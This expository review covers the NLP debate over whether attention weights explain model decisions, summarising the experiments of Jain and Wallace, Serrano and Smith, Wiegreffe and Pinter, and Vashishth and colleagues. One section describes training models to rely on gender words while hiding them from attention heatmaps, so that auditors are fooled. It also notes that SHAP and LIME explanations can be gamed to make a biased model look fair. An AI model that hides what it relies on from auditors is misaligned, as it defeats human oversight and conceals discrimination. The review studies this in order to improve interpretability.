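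Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the model's own attention component might be very unlikely to produce the adversarial weights. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) argued in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* that nobody would have relied on such weights as an explanation, because the model never outputs them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a fair test has to take the whole model into account.

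Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that a text may contain more than one sufficient reason for the same answer, and one of their own examples seems to be such a case. A story says in separate sentences that John and Sandra travelled to the garden, and the question is where Sandra is. According to Chaszczewicz, the search moved the weight from "garden" in Sandra's sentence to "garden" in John's, and the prediction changed by only 0.003. But both sentences give the same answer, so a model that relied on the wrong one would still be right.

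### The exception in the diabetes task

On one dataset, attention behaved as its defenders would expect when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Shuffling the weights changed the prediction a great deal, and the adversarial search found only weights similar to the originals. When the model predicted no diabetes, the search easily found very different weights.

Jain and Wallace suggested that a few words in a discharge summary are almost certain signs of diabetes, and that the predicted probability falls sharply when those words lose their attention weight. The summary of a patient without diabetes has no such words, so moving the weight makes little difference. This fits the equation for shuffled weights, in which the change is large only if the evidence differs strongly between positions.

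They called the case an exception. It matters because a doctor reading a heatmap would often be looking for just such a word. It also suggests that attention weights are more trustworthy when the evidence is in a few places than when it is spread through the text. But the weights can be just as concentrated in both situations, so someone who sees only the heatmap cannot tell which one applies.

### Removing weights until the decision changes

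In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019), working independently of Jain and Wallace, gave attention weights an easier test. They ignored the encoder and tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the output. Because they never traced the hidden states back to words, the way a recurrent encoder mixes words together could not explain a failure on this test.

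They trained models to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and to predict the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some models followed the hierarchical design of Yang and colleagues, with attention over words and then over sentences, and others had a single layer of attention over all the words. Some models used a recurrent encoder, some used a convolutional encoder (which mixes each word only with close neighbours), and some had no encoder. To remove a position, they set its weight in the final attention layer to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to one and ran the classifier again.

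They first removed only the position with the highest weight, and compared the effect with that of removing another position chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of test documents for which each removal changed the decision. These results are for the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, where each position is a sentence.

| Dataset | Only the highest weight | Only the random one | Either one | Neither |
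|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

This mildly supports attention. The highest weight was more likely than a random one to be decisive, and in the few cases where removing it changed the output less than removing the random one, the two weights were usually close. But in more than four fifths of documents, the decision stayed the same whichever of the two was removed, even though most documents had ten sentences or fewer. Serrano and Smith pointed out that several sentences may each be enough to reveal the topic of a question. In that case, no single sentence is necessary, whatever its weight.

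The next test therefore removed positions one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking puts the positions that support the decision at the top, so removing positions in that order should change the decision after few removals. The test compared the order given by the attention weights with a random order and two orders based on gradients. One used the derivative of the model's confidence in its decision with respect to each attention weight, and the other multiplied that derivative by the weight itself.

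Serrano and Smith took these gradients with respect to the attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace took theirs with respect to the words. In "film truly dreadful", the derivative of the total evidence with respect to a position's weight is the evidence at that position, and multiplying it by the weight gives the position's contribution. Serrano and Smith were in effect comparing a ranking by weight with rankings by evidence and by contribution.

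Removing positions in order of attention weight often changed the decision after fewer removals than removing them at random, but the gradient orders usually needed fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the plain gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test documents. In all 16, the documents for which the gradient order needed fewer removals outnumbered those for which the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

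The gradient had an advantage, since it directly estimates how the decision responds to each weight. Even so, smaller sets of positions were enough to change the decision, and ranking by attention weight didn't find them. The comparison also depends on how many positions are removed. When only the top position was removed, the plain gradient changed the decision less often than attention did in 14 of 24 models, including those without encoders. The product of gradient and weight did better than attention in all 24. In the single-layer convolutional model for Amazon reviews, removing the position with the highest product changed the decision in 35.4% of cases, against 8.1% for the highest attention weight. Attention weights evidently contain useful information, but they work better when combined with a measure of the evidence they multiply.

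The models often kept their decision until few positions were left. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, note that Serrano and Smith could sometimes remove more than 90% of positions without changing the output. An explanation that lists hundreds of words would be of little use to a reader, even if correct. Decisions changed much sooner in models with convolutional encoders, and sooner still in models without an encoder. In models without an encoder, attention ranked positions about as well as the gradient or better.

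Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance and is not a fail-safe indicator of it. Their experiments refute the claim that the positions with the highest weights are reliably the ones the decision depends on, but are consistent with the weaker claim that a position with a high weight is more likely to matter.

### Changing a weight to find a cause

All of these tests change the weights and observe the output, which is a common way to look for causes in science. Grimsley and colleagues examined the tests using an account of causation from the philosophy of science, on which a causal claim needs a "surgical" intervention, one that changes the supposed cause without altering anything else that could affect the result. They argued that such interventions on attention weights are impossible in text models, and that attention layers therefore cannot provide causal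 explanations, though they might provide other kinds.

Lowering the attention weight on one word, such as "truly", raises the weight on at least one other, which makes experiments that change the weights hard to interpret. If the output stays the same, the effects of these changes may have cancelled out, so the result is limited evidence against attention as an explanation. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, a 2024 mathematical analysis, found no definitive theoretical support for either side of the dispute.

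Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, limited their conclusions to the kinds of model they had tested, which did not include models that generate text. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports a related experiment on small generative models. The researchers added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which raised the weight on them by 16 to 24%. This had no effect on two models' behaviour and a mixed or possibly harmful effect on that of two others. The result is weaker than it seems, because the researchers confirmed the increase only for words five tokens back, while the behaviour they tested depended on words 40 to 90 tokens back.

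### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi and colleagues avoided the complaint about artificial weights by changing how the models were trained, so that the weights an auditor would see were the models' own. They wanted to know whether someone could build a model that uses a person's gender without its heatmap showing it.

They made a list of "impermissible" words for each task, such as "he", "she", "Mr" and "Ms", and added a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

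R = −λ log(1 − A)

A is the total attention weight on the listed words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when A is 0 and grows without limit as A approaches 1. Training still rewards correct answers, so the model does best if it keeps using the listed words but gives them little attention weight.

In the main task, models read a short biography and predicted whether its subject was a surgeon or another kind of physician. More than 80% of the surgeons in the data were men. Pruthi and colleagues also discarded nine tenths of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons, to make gender a strong predictor of the answer. Other models identified the gender of a biography's subject, judged the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, or predicted from a reference letter whether a graduate school had accepted the applicant.

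The table shows results for the recurrent models with the stronger of the two penalties. All figures are percentages, and those in brackets are the share of attention weight on the listed words.

| Task | Listed words | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training | Training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | Gender words | 93.3 | 96.4 (50.3) | 96.7 (under 0.01) |
| Gender | Gender words | 63.3 | 100 (96.8) | 100 (under 0.000001) |
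| Sentiment | The whole review | 49.1 | 76.9 (77.7) | 61.0 (0.07) |
| Admission | Rank and percentile | 74.7 | 77.5 (4.9) | 74.2 (under 0.01) |

The deception worked in the first two rows. The occupation model put almost no attention weight on gender words but was still more accurate than a model trained without them. That gap is only about three percentage points, so the gender task is more convincing, with 100% accuracy against 63.3%. The penalty worked less well on the other two tasks. The sentiment model lost most of its advantage, and the admission model did no better than one that never saw the ranks. BERT, which is much larger, kept its accuracy on all four tasks.

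The models could use the gender words in several ways while giving them little attention. When Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on these words to exactly zero in the recurrent gender model, it still classified more than 99% of biographies correctly, so the encoder must have passed the information to neighbouring positions. A simpler model with no encoder fell to about 50% in the same test. It had instead made the vectors for the gender words much longer, and a vector a hundred times longer contributes the same amount with a hundredth of the weight.

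Attention could be manipulated even in translation, where heatmaps have the strongest support. The researchers penalized attention to the source words that an alignment program matched to each word of a German translation. The weaker penalty cut the share of attention on those words from 20.6% to 7.0%, while the BLEU score fell only from 24.4 to 23.7. The stronger penalty cut the share to 1.1% and the score to 20.6, still above the 18.5 the model scored with uniform attention.

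### Would a reviewer notice?

Pruthi and colleagues showed predictions from the occupation models to three graduate students unfamiliar with the research. Each student saw 50 heatmaps from an ordinary model, 50 from a model trained with the penalty, and 50 from a model trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method to have weights as different as possible from the ordinary model's. All three models were about 96% accurate and used gender. For each prediction, the students said whether they thought gender had influenced it. After each set, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlighted words captured the factors behind the predictions.

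| Heatmaps from | Predictions judged to be influenced by gender | Trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 66% | 3.00 |
| Model trained for maximum difference | 0% | 1.00 |
| Model trained with the penalty | 0% | 2.67 |

The students distrusted the maximum-difference heatmaps, which usually put all the weight on one uninformative word. The heatmaps made with the penalty looked believable because the penalty removed weight only from gender words and left it on words such as "medicine". They were plausible but not faithful, the combination Jacovi and Goldberg consider dangerous.

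Three students are too few to estimate how often real auditors would be fooled. In *[Re] Reproducing Learning to Deceive With Attention-Based Explanations*, Habacker, Harrison and colleagues (2021) repeated the other experiments but left this one out for that reason. Still, the heatmaps were the students' only evidence about gender, and it's hard to see how a larger group could have detected what the heatmaps did not show.

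The replication covered every dataset except the reference letters, which were private, and averaged the results over five training runs. The main finding held up. With the stronger penalty, the recurrent occupation model was 96.5% accurate with 0.015% of its weight on gender words. Pruthi and colleagues had suspected that the smaller models failed on sentiment because they had too few parameters, but accuracy still fell when Habacker and colleagues made the embeddings four times as large. Habacker and colleagues thought the list of words was a more likely reason, because it covered the entire review and left the model no other words to use. In the biographies, the model could still use names such as "Mark".

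Names alone cannot explain the results, especially in the gender task. The penalized models may have stopped using the listed gender words and switched to names, but the models trained without those words could use the same names and were less accurate than the penalized models.

These experiments refute the claim that attention weights are safe to rely on in an audit, at least when the audited company trained the model and has something to hide. They don't show that ordinary training produces deceptive attention weights. In the ordinarily trained occupation model, gender words made up 6.5% of the text but received half of the attention weight, so its heatmaps correctly revealed the bias. Pruthi and colleagues concluded more narrowly that any insight from attention weights depends on knowing what objective the model was trained on.

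Other explanation methods have the same weakness. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 review, describes how developers can make a discriminating model look fair under SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that estimate each input's importance from the model's responses to altered inputs. Auditors with access to the model can test it more directly by changing "she" to "he" in a biography, along with any names, and checking whether the predicted occupation changes.

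## The reply that it depends on the test and on what an explanation is

Wiegreffe and Pinter answered Jain and Wallace later in 2019. Wiegreffe had used attention weights as explanations herself, in the study she co-wrote in which a physician rated snippets chosen by attention. She and Pinter argued that experiments with altered weights could not settle whether attention weights explain decisions, though they did not claim that the weights generally do. They proposed four tests that researchers can run on their own models.

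### Two objections to the altered heatmaps

Training fits a model's scoring function to its encoder and classifier, but the weights that Jain and Wallace substituted did not come from that function. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that people had trusted attention weights because the model had learned to produce them. Jain and Wallace also searched for new weights separately for each text, so the weights for one review did not have to be consistent with those for another. In Wiegreffe and Pinter's view, Jain and Wallace had found adversarial weights but no model that would produce them. Bibal and colleagues quote a stronger claim from a 2021 paper by Ju and colleagues, that a model with manipulated weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model".

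Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection was that attention weights offer one explanation among several possible ones, so the existence of another does not make the first false. They also thought that other sets of weights that gave the same output were bound to exist. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces them all to a single number. Since the weights must sum to one, 178 of them can vary freely, and keeping the output the same adds only one more equation. That leaves 177 directions in which to move the weights, so a search would probably find another set.

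Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) discussed the exchange in a joint talk, *Is "Attention = Explanation"?*. In it, Jain agreed that the attention component is the right thing to study, but asked why, in that case, researchers show heatmaps for a few examples. He also agreed that a decision can have several valid causes, but asked whether we can tell from attention which of them the model used.

That last question is harder for defenders of attention. If a driver says she came by the coast road, the existence of an inland road doesn't make her statement false, but it does refute the claim that she could only have come that way. Likewise, a heatmap accurately records the weights the model used, and adversarial weights refute only the stronger claim that the output depended on them. Many readers take a heatmap to show that dependence, however, so the adversarial results still matter.

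Wiegreffe and Pinter partly accepted this. They thought it reasonable to demand uniqueness from an explanation meant to reveal how a model connects its input to its output, but not from one meant to be plausible. A plausible explanation may resemble the story a person tells to justify a past action, regardless of what happened in the person's brain. Only people can judge whether an explanation is plausible, and Jain and Wallace had not asked people to do so.

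### Does the task need attention?

The four tests use six of Jain and Wallace's classification datasets and the same LSTM design. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of the model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

For the first test, Wiegreffe and Pinter compared ordinary models with models trained using uniform attention, which gives every position the same weight.

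| Dataset | Learned weights | Uniform weights |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |
| AG News (business or world) | 0.964 | 0.960 |

On the last three datasets, uniform attention lowered the score by less than one point out of a hundred. "Attention is not explanation if you don't need it," they wrote. They dropped the newsgroup and news datasets from the remaining tests and kept the single sentences as a borderline case. Dropping 20 Newsgroups matters for the earlier evidence because it was the dataset on which Jain and Wallace found the weakest agreement between attention weights and gradients.

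A small gap in this test means that the task can be done without learned weights. It doesn't show that an ordinary model ignores the weights it has learned, since a model trained with uniform attention may learn a different encoder to compensate. The result is also little help to someone who has already received a heatmap from a news classifier, because nothing in the heatmap shows that the model hardly needed attention. But the test takes only one extra training run, and it could spare researchers from interpreting weights that add nothing.

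### How much weights vary between training runs

Wiegreffe and Pinter next asked how much two heatmaps must differ for the difference to be remarkable. They trained eight models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the parameters' starting values, and measured how far each model's attention weights diverged from the original model's.

The weights changed surprisingly little from seed to seed on single sentences, but on the diabetes data they varied a great deal for patients without the diagnosis. Jain and Wallace's search had easily found very different weights for those same patients. Wiegreffe and Pinter considered that success less impressive because ordinary retraining also produced large differences.

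The same result can count against attention as an explanation. A hospital that retrained its model might see different words highlighted in the same patient's record, with no change in the diagnosis. Jain and Wiegreffe acknowledged in their talk that if weights vary widely between seeds while predictions hardly change, this does not support using the weights as faithful explanations. Each heatmap could still be faithful to its own model if the two training runs produced models that reach the same answers in different ways.

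### Learned weights as a guide for a simpler model

If attention weights were arbitrary, they should be useless outside the model that produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested this with a classifier that processes each word separately, so no word's vector contains information from its neighbours. They made the classifier combine the words using weights fixed in advance, during both training and testing, and compared it with a version that learned its own weights.

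| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Single sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the word-by-word classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

The LSTM's weights gave the best results on all four datasets. The word-by-word classifier with these weights outperformed an LSTM with uniform attention, though by only 0.002 on single sentences. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the weights capture some measure of a word's importance that does not depend on the model.

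This is the best evidence in their paper that ordinary training puts weight on informative words, and the diabetes result is especially strong. But the LSTM processes the whole text before it sets the weights, so the weights may carry part of its prediction. If the LSTM classifies a mixed review as negative, for example, it could put most of the weight on the negative words, and the simpler classifier would then get the answer right partly because the weights already reflected the LSTM's classification.

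### Training a whole model to disagree

The fourth test answers their own complaint about detached weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model, with its own encoder and scoring function, to make the same predictions as the original while using different attention weights. Training minimized

L = Σ [TVD(ŷ′, ŷ) − λ KL(α′‖α)]

where the sum runs over the texts in a training batch. Here ŷ and α are the original model's prediction and weights for a text, and ŷ′ and α′ are the second model's. The first term penalizes different predictions, the second rewards different weights, and λ sets the balance between them. One set of parameters has to work for every text, which leaves far less freedom than a separate search for each.

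Wiegreffe and Pinter found such a model for each of the four datasets. Each model's weights diverged from the original's by more than 0.4 on average, out of a maximum of 0.69, but its F1 score was about as high. The predicted probabilities differed by only 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points on average.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted the change in predictions against the divergence in weights as λ increased. If attention were hard to manipulate, predictions would start to change as soon as the weights did. On most datasets the predictions changed slowly at first, which they accepted as support for Jain and Wallace. But they said the original experiments had considerably exaggerated the effect, because the separate searches had reached much greater divergence for the same change in predictions. In a review containing the phrase "brilliant and moving performances", the separate search had put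 all the weight on one word, while the trained adversary left several words with more than a tenth of the weight each. The weights were hardest to manipulate for patients with diabetes, where Jain and Wallace had also found that attention behaved as its defenders expect.

Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the adversarial weights to the word-by-word classifier. For this they used models trained with λ at 0.001, which had more extreme weights.

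| Dataset | Divergence from the original weights | Adversarial model's own F1 | Word-by-word F1 with adversarial weights | Word-by-word F1 with original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.646 | 0.690 | 0.503 | 0.753 |
| Anemia | 0.576 | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| Single sentences | 0.623 | 0.815 | 0.592 | 0.824 |
| IMDB | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.905 |

On every dataset except anemia, the adversarial weights were much worse guides than the original ones, so Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that the two sets are not equally good explanations. They attributed the anemia result to skewed data and a few informative words, which made the original weights hard to replace and kept the adversarial ones closer to them. The diabetes comparison is harder to interpret because the adversarial model was also a worse classifier, with an F1 score of 0.690 against the original's 0.775.

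The IMDB result does not have this problem, and it gives some support to each side. The adversarial model classified reviews as well as the original, but its weights were less informative about the words than uniform weights, which scored 0.863. Its encoder had presumably carried the evidence from the informative words to other positions. So ordinary training produces weights that contain information about the words, but the model's design does not require this. Pruthi and colleagues' models support the second point, since they used gender words while giving them almost no weight.

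### What the two sides agree on

Wiegreffe and Pinter found Jain and Wallace's correlation experiments convincing. They confirmed that adversarial weights exist for LSTM models on some tasks, and said this should give pause to anyone who wants attention to provide the one true account of how a model reached its output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2020), in *Explaining machine learning models for natural language*, also warned that a heatmap can mislead when hidden states mix information from different words.

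In a 2019 talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter summarized their position as three conditions for using attention as a faithful explanation: the model needs attention to perform well, the weights are hard to manipulate, and they remain useful outside the model. By these standards, the diabetes model does fairly well, while the news classifiers fail the first condition.

By 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that attention in LSTM models can be a faithful explanation under some conditions, depending on the dataset and the model. They were more pessimistic about transformers. They counted about 160,000 attention patterns in a 13-billion-parameter Llama model processing 100 tokens, and judged that attention was no longer very useful for explaining individual outputs, but was still worth studying to learn how such models work in general.

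### How faithful is faithful enough?

Jacovi and Goldberg traced the disagreement to assumptions behind tests of faithfulness, which are often unstated. One is that if a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, it must have reasoned similarly. Jain and Wallace relied on this when they treated two very different heatmaps for the same text and output as evidence against both. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Heatmaps in general also depend on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently.

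Jacovi and Goldberg did not defend these assumptions, and the experiments give reasons to doubt them. The IMDB adversary made nearly the same predictions as the original model but very likely computed them differently. If so, faithful heatmaps for the two models should differ, as these did. The independence assumption fails even in "film truly dreadful", where removing "truly" moves most of its weight to "dreadful".

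They also advised against using right answers provided by people to evaluate faithfulness, because a faithful explanation has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. That advice counts against the word-by-word test. Its F1 scores measure how well the attention weights help to predict the labels people gave, which is different from measuring how the LSTM reached its own predictions.

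Their proposal to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree also means that a model's attention weights can be more faithful for some kinds of input than for others. In the diabetes model, for instance, a heatmap might be reliable enough to use when the model predicts the disease but not when it doesn't. A yes-or-no standard would reject the method altogether because of the second group of patients.

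The trouble with this proposal is that a scale without units can excuse almost any method. Jacovi and Goldberg left it to other researchers to work out a formal measure, and for a judge or a doctor "somewhat faithful" is not much help. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a more exact definition, under which an explanation is faithful only relative to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ. It has to meet two conditions:

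- **Agreement:** the importance scores predict the effects of the interventions to within ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered the altered states that the interventions produce.

Anyone who calls a heatmap faithful would then have to say which changes it predicts and how accurately. The validity condition also makes Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint precise, because ordinary training never prepares a classifier for shuffled attention weights. Applied strictly, though, the condition would invalidate most of the tests in this dispute, since ordinary training doesn't prepare a model for texts with missing words either. Heatmaps from existing models would also fail, for lack of a valid test. The definition is therefore more useful for designing a new model than for understanding an existing one.

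### Is changing the weights a fair experiment?

Grimsley and colleagues agreed with Wiegreffe and Pinter about detached weights and built on that point to argue against causal explanations from attention. They used the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which an explanation must show how the outcome would have differed if its causes had been different. They argued that nobody can intervene on attention weights surgically, because the weights result from a long series of interdependent calculations. They concluded that attention cannot, by definition, be a causal explanation, regardless of experimental results.

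For the classifiers in this dispute, that conclusion seems too strong. Jain and Wallace held the hidden states constant, and after that point the weights can affect the output only through the weighted sum. Cutting the weights off from the scoring function is also acceptable in a causal experiment. A drug trial assigns the drug at random so that patients' health doesn't determine who takes it, and replacing the learned weights does much the same for attention. An experimenter can't change one weight alone, but can treat the whole set of weights as the cause.

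A narrower version of the argument still holds. These experiments can show how the output depends on the attention weights when the hidden states are held fixed, but a reader wants to know how it depends on the words. When an encoder has mixed information from different words into each hidden state, changing the attention weights can't isolate the effect of one word, so an experimenter has to change the text to find it.

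Grimsley and colleagues also pointed out that a strange heatmap is not necessarily wrong, since a model may depend on words that no person would choose. They worried that a false causal explanation could mislead people who act on it. For example, someone refused a loan might work hard to change a factor that has no effect on the decision.

They recommended that researchers look for explanations that do not trace causes. One of their examples is the puzzle of the bridges of Königsberg. The layout of the bridges explains why nobody can cross each one exactly once in a single walk, whatever route they take. Wiegreffe and Pinter's point about 179 tokens and a single output is an explanation of this kind, because it accounts for alternative weights by counting, without following any particular prediction through the network. But it describes a whole class of models, so a patient can't learn from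 it why a model reached a particular diagnosis.

Since then, researchers have mostly moved towards more intervention. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how researchers came to remove whole attention heads and measure the effect on the model. Some researchers replace a head's output with its average over a dataset instead of zero, so that the rest of the model receives something closer to its usual input. Even in carefully designed experiments, the importance of a head depends on which other heads are present. If two heads do the same job, removing both has a large effect even though removing either one alone has little.

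### Using methods built for the purpose

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone would use attention to find out which words mattered. They observed that researchers in the dispute rarely say who an explanation is for, but usually have in mind a developer who wants to know which input words were most relevant to a prediction. Saliency methods, which assign an importance score to each part of the input, were designed for that purpose. They typically follow the whole computation from the words to the output, while an attention weight describes only one step. Bastings and Filippova also found it odd that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could use the gradients directly.

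The methods they describe go beyond plain gradients, which measure only how sensitive the output is to each word. Multiplying the gradient by the word's embedding estimates how much that word, as it stands, adds to the output:

sᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ) · xᵢ

Here xᵢ is the embedding of word i and ∇f(xᵢ) is the gradient of the output with respect to it. The film example shows the difference if we use each position's evidence in place of its embedding. The plain gradient ranked "truly" first, at 0.12 against 0.05 for "dreadful". Multiplying by the evidence gives −0.02 for "truly" and −0.18 for "dreadful", so "dreadful", which contributed most to the output, now has by far the larger score in absolute value.

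Even this can fail when a model is very confident, because its output then barely responds to small changes and all the gradients are close to zero. Integrated gradients, another of the methods they describe, deals with this by starting from a neutral input, such as embeddings of all zeros, and moving towards the real text in m small steps:

sᵢ = (1/m) Σₖ ∇f(bᵢ + (k/m)(xᵢ − bᵢ)) · (xᵢ − bᵢ)

The vector bᵢ is the neutral embedding for word i, and k counts the steps from 1 to m. The method moves all the word embeddings together and averages the gradients over the m steps.

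Bastings and Filippova were not persuaded by the argument that attention weights are convenient, since a developer can get gradients with one line of code and one backward pass. They cite a 2019 paper by Ding and colleagues in which saliency methods produced better word alignments than attention did, even in translation, where attention heatmaps began. Serrano and Smith's results also support them, since attention weights identified decisive positions better when multiplied by gradients.

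Bibal and colleagues offered two answers. The first is that a model learns attention weights anyway, so it would be useful if they also served as explanations. The second is that the debate has prompted researchers to develop versions of attention that explain more. The first is a hope and the second is a reason to do research on attention, so neither gives a developer a reason to prefer an ordinary attention heatmap today.

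A better answer is that saliency methods have problems too. Chaszczewicz describes a 2018 study of image classifiers in which researchers replaced trained parameters with random ones, or trained models on random labels. Only two of the saliency methods they tested fully passed both checks. The others produced much the same maps as before, even when the model was only guessing. Later work found that a method that fails such a check on one network and task may still respond properly on another. Bastings and Filippova themselves did not endorse any particular method.

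These problems mean that a developer should test a saliency method before relying on it, but they don't make attention weights any better at measuring the importance of words. For that purpose, Bastings and Filippova have the stronger case. They still considered the role of attention inside a model a good subject for research, and a saliency score for a word doesn't describe what a particular attention head does or where it moves information.

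## The view that it depends on the task

Most of the experiments in the dispute used models that classify a single text. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues argued that this choice of task caused the disagreement. They accepted that attention weights do not explain a decision about one text, such as a film review, but thought the weights do reflect a model's reasoning when it processes one text in relation to another or translates a sentence. If so, Jain and Wallace were right about film reviews, and the researchers who found alignments and grammar in attention weights were right about their own models.

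### A proof that attention over one text is a gate

The argument starts from the gated linear unit, which Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, used in a network that predicts the next word of a text. The unit computes a signal and a gate from the same input X, and multiplies them:

h(X) = (X ∗ W + b) ⊙ σ(X ∗ V + c)

W, V, b and c are parameters. The star stands for convolution, which combines each position with a few positions before it, and ⊙ multiplies component by component. The sigmoid function σ gives every component of every vector its own gate between 0 and 1. Dauphin and colleagues left out the tanh that LSTM-style gating also applies to the signal. This let signals and gradients pass through an open gate without shrinking, which made their network learn faster. They wrote that gates let the model select which words or features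 are relevant to the next word.

The unit's general form is h(X) = f(X) ⊙ σ(g(X)). Vashishth and colleagues turned this into attention with three substitutions. They took f to be the identity, so that the signal is just the hidden states, used the attention score v · tanh(Whᵢ + b) at position i for g, and replaced the sigmoid with softmax. The output at position i is then αᵢhᵢ, the hidden state times its attention weight, and adding up the positions gives the usual weighted sum.

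In two-text tasks and translation, the score also includes the query, which comes from the second text or the decoder. Vashishth and colleagues said attention cannot be reduced to gating in either case because the score depends on more than the input being gated. They concluded that the weights in single-text tasks "cannot be interpreted as attention" and therefore do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction.

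### Where the proof falls short

Replacing the sigmoid with softmax makes each position's weight depend on the scores of the other positions, because the weights must sum to a fixed total. In "film truly dreadful", removing "truly" roughly triples the attention weight on "dreadful". A sigmoid gate on "dreadful" would stay at 0.73 either way, since it depends only on that word's own score.

The second text is also a weak reason to say that attention is no longer a gate. For any given question or hypothesis, q is a fixed vector, and the weight still multiplies the hidden state. The gates in an LSTM depend on both the current word and the network's previous state, and they are widely accepted as gates. With a second text, attention therefore can't be a gated linear unit, in which signal and gate come from the same input, but it could be another kind of gate.

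Even if the proof were sound, its conclusion would also require that gates explain nothing. A gate causally affects the output, since closing it stops the signal. Dauphin and colleagues describe gates as a way to select relevant words, which is close to what people have claimed about attention heatmaps. Raiman had already used gates as explanations. In *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018) examined how strongly a model's decision responded to its LSTM gates and its attention, to understand how the model compared two sentences. Whether a gate explains a decision depends on what it lets through and how much that affects the output, so calling something a gate does not settle the question.

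### The cost of changing the weights

The experiments in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* are more informative than the proof. Vashishth and colleagues tested recurrent models with additive attention. In some tests they shuffled a trained model's attention weights or made them uniform, and in others they used uniform weights from the start of training.

One of the datasets was SNLI, which has 570,000 pairs of English sentences for the entailment task that Rocktäschel and colleagues had used. Researchers call the first sentence of each pair the premise and the second the hypothesis. The table gives each model's score with learned weights and the points it lost under each change. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU.

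| Task | Learned weights | Shuffled after training | Uniform after training | Uniform in training and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 90.7 | −5.1 | −6.3 | −0.8 |
| AG News topics | 96.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Yelp ratings | 66.7 | −7.8 | −6.3 | −0.5 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 75.7 | −41.0 | −42.9 | −41.8 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −54.8 | −55.9 | −30.8 |
| Multi30k translation | 31.3 | −29.7 | −29.4 | −10.4 |

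The difference between the tasks remains large after accounting for chance. Shuffling removed about an eighth of the IMDB model's accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, but almost all of the SNLI model's accuracy above chance.

The last column measures whether a task needs learned weights, as Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline did. The two columns before it measure whether a model that has learned weights relies on them. A model can learn the film-review task almost as well with uniform attention, but a model trained in the ordinary way makes more mistakes when someone changes its weights. The loss was larger in a hierarchical model of Yelp reviews, where shuffling the weights lowered the score by 10.7 points from 65.8. Vashishth and colleagues attributed the losses in single-text tasks to damage to the gating mechanism, but such damage would still mean that the weights affected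 the output.

Gating also does not explain why these losses are small. They could also be small because the hidden states at different positions are alike, as the earlier equation for shuffled weights suggests. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured this similarity as the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of all of them. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. On IMDB the average was 0.69, against 0.08 for vectors pointing in random directions. Adding a penalty for similar hidden states lowered the average to 0.08 and reduced accuracy by only about one point. Models trained with this penalty were sensitive to shuffling, even though, by the proof above, their attention over a single text is just as much a gate.

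However, similar hidden states cannot explain the contrast between tasks or the size of the losses in two-text tasks. Mohankumar and colleagues found that hidden states in ordinary models had an average similarity between 0.43 and 0.77 across all their datasets, including the two-text tasks SNLI and question answering.

### How the second text reaches the classifier

The two-text models encode the premise and the hypothesis separately. They use the hypothesis only as the query for scoring the words of the premise, and the classifier receives only c, the weighted sum of the premise's hidden states. The hypothesis can therefore affect c only through the weights. If every weight is 1/T, where T is the number of words in the premise, then c is the average of the premise's hidden states, and the model has to judge whether the hypothesis follows from the premise without any information about the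 hypothesis.

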